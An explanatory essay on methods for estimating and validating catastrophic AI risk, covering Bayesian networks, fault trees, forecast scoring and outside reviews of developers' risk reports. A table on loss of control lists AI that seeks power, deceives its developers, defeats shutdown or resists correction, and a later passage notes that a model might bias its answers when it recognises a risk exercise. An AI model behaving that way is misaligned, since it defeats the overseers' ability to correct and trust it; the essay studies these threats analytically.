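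SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. Older research on elicitation supports splitting questions up. A single total also wouldn't show defenders which step to strengthen. But SaferAI conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions, and it hasn't yet compared the two approaches or checked its models against incident data.

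Asking the broad question as well adds only one answer to the 50 that each expert already gives. If the parts multiply to €50 million and the direct answers centre on €500 million, either the formula or the experts' reasoning leaves out something large.

### Harm without a sequence of steps

Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They make no such claim for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. Their claim therefore leaves out much of systemic risk in the financial sense.

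The formula works only when someone can count the attempts and each causes its own damage. It doesn't fit a gradual loss of trust, which has no separate attempts, or a cascade, where the damage from one failure depends on how easily it spreads, as in the contagion model. A Bayesian network can't represent feedback directly because its arrows can't form a loop. To model selling that lowers a price and so causes more selling, modellers need a separate copy of the network for each period, and they have to estimate many more numbers.

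The method also handles tail risks poorly. Its simulation varies the inputs but leaves out chance variation from year to year, so it produces a distribution of possible average annual losses. If analysts knew the exact probability and size of Risk B, the rare €10 billion loss, the simulation would output €10 million a year with no spread. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tails separately.

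Choosing scenarios partly by how often similar events have happened favours losses of a familiar size. By contrast, GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a report by Matthew van der Merwe on a cyberattack that blacks out around 100 million people in the United States for about a week. That would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

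For events without precedent, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, prefer coarse bands that span orders of magnitude. Assessors list an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

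The framework estimates likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. With illustrative bands of 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, the product lies between 0.001% and 1%. That range is unsatisfyingly wide, but without data, a single figure such as 0.1% would be falsely precise.

Bands can rank dangers that differ by factors of a hundred, but they are of little use for claim D, because a risk that doubles from 2% to 4% stays in the same band. The framework does extend further along the path to harm than SaferAI's, and includes effects that spread through connected systems. Murray and colleagues object that its search for hazards can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

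### Networks for setting thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. Most describe a capability in words such as "meaningful" or "significant", without a number. Exceptions include Magic, which uses a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, and xAI, which defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Many companies also compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If each model raises the risk by 20% over the previous one and no company considers 20% significant, the risk is about 2.5 times as high after five models without any of them crossing a threshold.

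Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network whose final node gives the probability that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Benchmark results, incident reports and expert opinions feed the other nodes, and new evidence updates the whole network. An expert's opinion can be treated as a number of imaginary observations. For example, an estimated success rate of 10% could count as 2 successes in 20 attempts. If a later trial finds 8 successes in 30 attempts, the updated estimate is (2 + 8)/(20 + 30), or 20%.

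*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, presents this proposal alongside SaferAI's method. Both use Bayesian networks and differ mainly in purpose. SaferAI estimates damage in dollars, while Jackson and colleagues want to monitor how close a risk is to a limit. They illustrate the idea with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. They also cite research that used Bayesian networks to model chain reactions in chemical plants, so it may be possible to model cascades whose layout is known. The network's structure and numbers both need regular revision, which would take a permanent staff.

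### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A June 2026 preprint applies fault and event trees to the much broader question of whether humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It reports a median probability of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The model has six threats. Each has a probability of arising and two or three barriers, such as monitoring or a shutdown switch, that may fail. These are the most likely values, with the barriers multiplied together:

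| Threat | Chance it arises | Chance all barriers fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI that seeks power | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI that deceives its developers | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI whose values nobody can correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI that defeats shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use by people | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

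The products add up to about 12.4%. The simulation gives slightly more because several input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

The interval is narrow because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently. In a typical run, some are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. But the errors probably share causes. If alignment techniques, which keep an AI system's goals in line with its developers' intentions, work worse than the preprint assumes, they will do so on all three paths where they serve as a barrier. If every input errs in the same direction and to the same degree, the same ranges produce a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%.

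The preprint's own sensitivity analysis gives results outside the published interval. Setting only the six starting probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%.

Changes to the model's structure affect the estimate at least as much. Adding one barrier with a 50% chance of failing to each path would halve the estimate to 6.4%. The model also adds the threats' probabilities as if no two threats could occur together, although an AI system that seeks power may well deceive its developers too. At the top of their ranges, the six starting probabilities total 128%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot total more than 100%.

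Many inputs have little evidence behind them. According to the notes, no source directly gives the number for several barriers, and the author inferred it. The author finds the preprint's result consistent with expert surveys, but this agreement adds little evidence because the inputs come partly from the same surveys and essays.

The preprint presents its severity score, 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, as the severity if control is lost. This is a mistake, because the formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the same inputs add up to about 14, which is off the scale. The low score is therefore no reason to think that a loss of control would be mild.

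The 12.8% may still be a reasonable opinion. The interval shows how much the estimate varies under one set of assumptions and does not account for the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

### Comparing an estimate with a tolerable level

Regulators in other industries compare such estimates with a fixed limit. As Murray and colleagues report, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of constant flight by a single aircraft. The US benchmark for nuclear reactors is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

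Whether an uncertain estimate meets a limit can depend on how the estimate is summarized. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the estimate has a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1 in 20,000 and a 90% interval from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. The median is below the limit, but the mean, about 1 in 7,500, is above it. A regulator therefore has to state in advance whether the median, the mean or an upper bound counts.

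Nobody can test an aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which satisfies the rule. But if 1% of failures disable both systems, the joint rate rises to about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate the rule allows.

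An AI equivalent would first need a unit of exposure. Even a rate of one catastrophe per billion queries would mean a catastrophe every day at a billion queries a day. To limit catastrophes to one in 1,000 years at that volume, the rate would have to be below 3 in 10^15 queries. By the 3/n rule, testing this directly would take about 3,000 years of use at that volume without a catastrophe.

Developers would therefore have to calculate the rate from separate safeguards, as aircraft engineers do. This would work only if they could measure each safeguard's failure rate and show that the safeguards don't fail together. The experiments on shared errors make the second condition doubtful when one language model checks another. The estimate would also have to hold after updates and against attackers who adapt, which aircraft parts rarely face.

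*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with hard guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are difficult for AI because developers can't fully explain how their models work, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe systems. In the meantime, some hard rules can apply outside the model. For instance, a technical control could prevent the lenders' supplier from sending an update to more than one lender in the first 24 hours, which would limit the damage regardless of the probability of a fault.

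Setting the limit is a "societal, not statistical, challenge", as Jackson and colleagues put it, since the people who bear the risk of cyberattacks mostly don't choose it. Even a simple limit on uplift depends on facts that are still uncertain, such as how much damage cybercrime already causes. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* raises the question of whether companies should act once AI increases cybercrime by 10%, or only at some higher figure. A 10% limit would allow $10 billion of extra damage a year if the baseline is $100 billion, and $50 billion if it is $500 billion.

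## How risk estimates can be checked

A limit on risk is of little use if nobody can tell whether the estimate compared with it is any good. The obvious check is to wait and see, which works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance over the next five years and another gives it 10%. If the five years pass quietly, the first expert had assigned a 99% chance to what happened and the second had assigned 90%. Someone who started out thinking that either expert was equally likely to be right should now believe the first with probability

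0.99/(0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

Five quiet years have moved that belief only from 50% to 52%. Each further quiet five-year period multiplies the odds by 1.1, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 periods, or 160 years. Even against the highest figure from the 2026 Delphi panel, 21.5%, a rival estimate of 1% would rise only from 50% to 56% in probability after five quiet years.

A catastrophe would be much more informative than five years without one, since it would favour the 10% estimate over the 1% estimate by ten to one, but the estimates are meant to help prevent a catastrophe. Waiting is a reasonable test only for high estimates. If someone put the five-year chance at 90%, five years without a catastrophe would favour the 1% estimate by about ten to one.

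### What can be tested sooner

Most estimates of rare disasters depend on claims about more common events, which can be checked within months. Suppose a scenario model predicts that AI raises novices' success rate at one step of a cyberattack from 20% to 40%. In a trial, 20 of 100 novices succeed without AI and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The measured gain is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 17, so the predicted gain of 20 points looks too high. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions before trials begin, and they expect trials to be the least noisy check available.

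Precursors are events that usually come before a disaster. If a model predicts 30 intrusions a year into the control systems of power grids, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that each causes a large blackout, it puts the risk of such a blackout at about 3% a year. If operators then find only five intrusions in a year, either the prediction of 30 was far too high or they are missing most of them. A year of counts can therefore expose an error in the predicted number of intrusions, though it doesn't test the 1 in 1,000 chance.

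Risk models can also be checked by comparing the changes they predict in yearly losses with what happens. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistently measured losses stay flat, that is significant evidence against the model. One of their models already makes a prediction of this kind about double extortion, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to publish it. It predicts many more such attacks per criminal group once AI systems solve nearly all of BountyBench, the benchmark of real software flaws. They think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice.

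A failed prediction of this sort would be hard to interpret, though. Their models assume no working safeguards and no improvement in defence, so attacks could stay flat because defenders improved. Murray and colleagues also point out that AI capabilities and attack statistics both change constantly, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to the other. The prediction would be a better test if it specified in advance the number of attacks, the source of the count and the defences it assumes.

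### Scoring many forecasts together

An analyst can learn a lot from a set of forecasts, but almost nothing from a single forecast about a rare event. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Take 20 possible incidents, of which two happen. A forecaster who gave each one a 10% chance scores

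(2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²)/20 = 0.09

Suppose two of 20 possible incidents happen. A forecaster who said 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who said 10% every time was perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. One who gave 60% to the two incidents that happened and 5% to the rest scores about 0.02, because the Brier score depends on how well forecasts separate the incidents that happen from those that don't, as well as on calibration.

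The Brier score is less good at separating small probabilities. A forecaster who gave each of the 20 incidents a 1% chance scores 0.098, hardly worse than the 0.09 for a 10% forecast, although two incidents happened, ten times as many as the 1% forecast implied. Comparing the probabilities that each forecast gave to the actual outcomes, as in the calculation for quiet years, shows the difference much better. The 20 outcomes favour 10% over 1% by about 18 to 1, whereas a single quiet period gave a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. This comparison assumes that the incidents are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one faulty update caused both.

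People who forecast small events well may not forecast large ones well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risks. A good record is still a reason to trust someone's estimates of similar events, such as next year's ransomware losses.

### Why AI risk models lack a track record

Analysts usually check a risk model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened, which is called retrospective validation. Flood insurers, for example, can check a model against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that AI risk modellers mostly can't do this because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Even for cyberattacks, sources disagree so widely about the damage that an analyst who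 switches between them could see a large rise when the actual damage hadn't changed.

Attacks carried out without AI, which serve as the baseline, are also becoming harder to find as criminals use AI in their ordinary work. Records of software flaws don't usually note whether AI helped. The workshop paper suggests that measuring uplift may eventually require trials with recruited participants, because no comparison group will be left in the real world.

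Because there were no outcomes to compare, the workshop participants considered checks on the model itself. In one such check, sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. In the earlier event tree for the twenty lenders, a bad update had an expected yearly loss of €254,000. Doubling the cost of a quickly noticed fault from €5 million to €10 million raises this loss by only 6%, but the loss doubles if the trial at a single lender stops 60% of bad updates instead of 80%. An analyst with money for only one experiment should therefore measure how well the trial works.

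A related check uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of an attack and raises the number of attempts by half, so that expected damage rises from €10 million to €30 million. Doubling the success rate adds €10 million if the analyst applies it before the increase in attempts, and €15 million if the analyst applies it after. Its Shapley value is the average, €12.5 million, and the remaining €7.5 million of the increase is the share due to the additional attempts. The analyst repeats this with estimates from other experts and checks whether the success rate still contributes the most.

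These checks show whether a model is stable, but a stable model can still be wrong. For example, panels that all overlook the same safeguard may still produce matching rankings. The workshop paper acknowledges that internal checks can't guarantee accuracy. It describes partial validation as more promising. This method tests individual components of a model against trials like the one with novices.

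*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that continually revises its estimate of a deployed AI's risk, and proves that it keeps risk within a budget under stated assumptions. But the system infers risk from the AI's behaviour and never observes the expected harm directly, so even with this proof, someone still has to calibrate its ratings against real harm.

Using several models helps in a more modest way. Two models might estimate yearly damage at €20 million and €200 million, yet both show that testing updates at one lender reduces damage more than hiring extra reviewers. A company could use that shared result to choose between the safeguards, but it would not help a regulator check whether the damage exceeds a limit. The participants also favoured keeping a list of every assumption with its evidence, and revising the model when an assumption fails or a much more capable AI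 system appears, as well as on fixed dates.

### Planting false estimates

Modellers can also test the people who review their estimates. Murray and colleagues had a cybersecurity expert review twelve probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasons to match.

| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
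|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data for extortion | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer leaned towards the original figure all three times, but this is too little evidence for Murray and colleagues to conclude that the process works as planned, even just for cyberattacks. They had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which would make anyone more suspicious than usual. Two of the three objections were mild, and three successes out of three are compatible with a reviewer who catches as few as 37% of such errors.

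The biggest gap is that Murray and colleagues don't report how the reviewer reacted to the nine genuine estimates. If the reviewer objected to only three of the twelve estimates, the chance of picking exactly the three falsified ones at random would be 1 in 220, so the result would be impressive. If the reviewer objected to nine, the chance of including all three at random would be 38%.

The experiment also compares the reviewer with the modellers rather than with the truth. The notes for all three original estimates include a warning that the source material is weak, so both could be wrong in the same way. A stronger version would use several reviewers, give them no warning, include some small errors and publish every reaction. It would still test only whether reviewers pay attention, but that is worth knowing because a careless review gives false reassurance.

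### Half a century after the Reactor Safety Study

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) is one of the few large risk models old enough to compare with decades of events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* names it as a particular inspiration. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year).

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it considered their error ranges greatly understated. The group also said the study's summary described its contents poorly, though it supported wider use of the method. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.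 The partial core melt at Three Mile Island happened that March.

By 1979, American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. If it was 1 in 2,000, the chance was about 22%. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher rate, and anyone judging the study that year had good reason to think its estimate was too low.

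The longer record is much less clear. American reactors of the kind the study covered have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years and have still had only one core melt. The probability of exactly one melt is 19% if the rate is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and 21% if it is 1 in 2,000, so fifty years of operation barely help to choose between these rates, even though they differ by a factor of ten. Operators also made reactors safer after 1979, so the later years don't directly test the rate for the plants of 1975.

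The study's warning about minor faults, which the Three Mile Island accident supported, has held up better than its estimate of total risk. AI risk models may also help find the weak step long before anyone can confirm their estimates of total risk. But the Lewis group's criticism of the study's error ranges applies more strongly to AI models, because nuclear engineers at least had failure records for pumps and valves.

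### Forecasts under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice already requires one kind of forecast that events could contradict. Providers define tiers for each systemic risk, usually by what a model can do. They must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers must explain their assumptions.

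Suppose a provider gives a 20% chance of passing the tier by the end of 2026, 50% by the middle of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2027. If it passes the tier in March 2027, the Brier score over the three dates is

(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2²)/3 = 0.11

A provider that answers "between 2026 and 2030" gives the AI Office much less to score. With four specified risks and perhaps 5 to 15 providers, there could be 20 to 60 forecasts at a time. These forecasts would not be independent, because a general jump in AI capability could make most of the predicted dates too late at once.

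The provider usually judges whether its own model has passed a tier, so it can make a forecast come true by reading the definition strictly. The tiers also mostly describe capabilities rather than harm. A company could predict exactly when its model will be able to find serious software flaws and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the resulting damage. The forecasts are still worth scoring, because a provider that is repeatedly surprised by its own models needs a larger safety margin. Outsiders can score them only if they become public, and the Code doesn't require providers to publish their full frameworks.

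### Checking a company's figures from outside

In 2026 outside reviewers had a rare chance to compare a developer's public statements about risk with its private evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR published two versions of its review, and the second anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.

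According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

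The public wording therefore understated how fast research might already be accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction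 to well-specified tasks.

Readers can't repeat most of this check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where redactions mattered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied only on the company's internal report. A reviewer who sees only the report can test its reasoning but can't discover evidence the company left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions.

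The same August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for an independent one. The workshop paper warns of circularity when AI systems help estimate AI risks, because a capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and give biased answers as a result.

### The dispute over false precision

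Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models are worth building with such poor data. More steps require more guesses, and the result can look accurate while depending heavily on guesses nobody has checked. The steps are also correlated in ways that modellers usually ignore. Five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45, so a model that adds detail can quickly need more correlations than anyone could estimate.

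People can also use a risk estimate in ways its makers never intended. Since no risk model covers every scenario, the workshop paper suggests that many current estimates are lower bounds. A company could present such an estimate as the total risk and release an AI model because the figure falls below a limit. It could also adjust uncertain inputs until the figure falls below that limit. The summary of the Reactor Safety Study is a cautionary example, because it gave the public a confident total that the reviewers could not support.

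Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong, so modellers learn little from them. In the headings of its August report, for example, Anthropic calls one kind of unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and another outcome "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% to one reader and 10% to another, both could accept the heading but disagree about whether to release the model. No single outcome would show which reader had understood it correctly.

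The argument over the factor of two shows both a benefit and a drawback of using numbers. METR could challenge the public statement because it contained a number, and "significantly faster" alone would have been nearly impossible to dispute. But when reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, it doesn't matter whether the best estimate is 1.97 or 2.03, and a rule that depends on the difference encourages people to argue over the second decimal place.

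Modellers can resolve much of the dispute over risk estimates by publishing ranges, listing what they left out and stating in advance which observation would make them revise the estimate. For example, "between 0.1% and 3% a year, excluding attacks by states" is less precise than "0.8%" but easier to criticise than "unlikely". To estimate how large the loss would be after a known fault, modellers can measure exposure to the fault without estimating the probability of a rare event.

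The two sides would still want different evidence before relying on a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues look for agreement between independent methods, and then for predictions that match the results of trials with AI-assisted attackers or security companies' data. They accept that agreement alone isn't enough, since two methods can share an error. The workshop paper suggests that the sceptics' standard would depend on how the estimate is used. A rough estimate may be enough for deciding where to spend money if it ranks safeguards correctly, but setting a limit on catastrophic risk requires cautious assumptions and an upper bound, checked by people who neither built the model nor work for the developer.

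A company could reasonably use an unvalidated risk model to choose between two safeguards, because a mistake would only reduce efficiency somewhat. Before it uses the same model to show that a release is safe, it seems right to require the company to publish predictions that could turn out wrong and let someone else score them.
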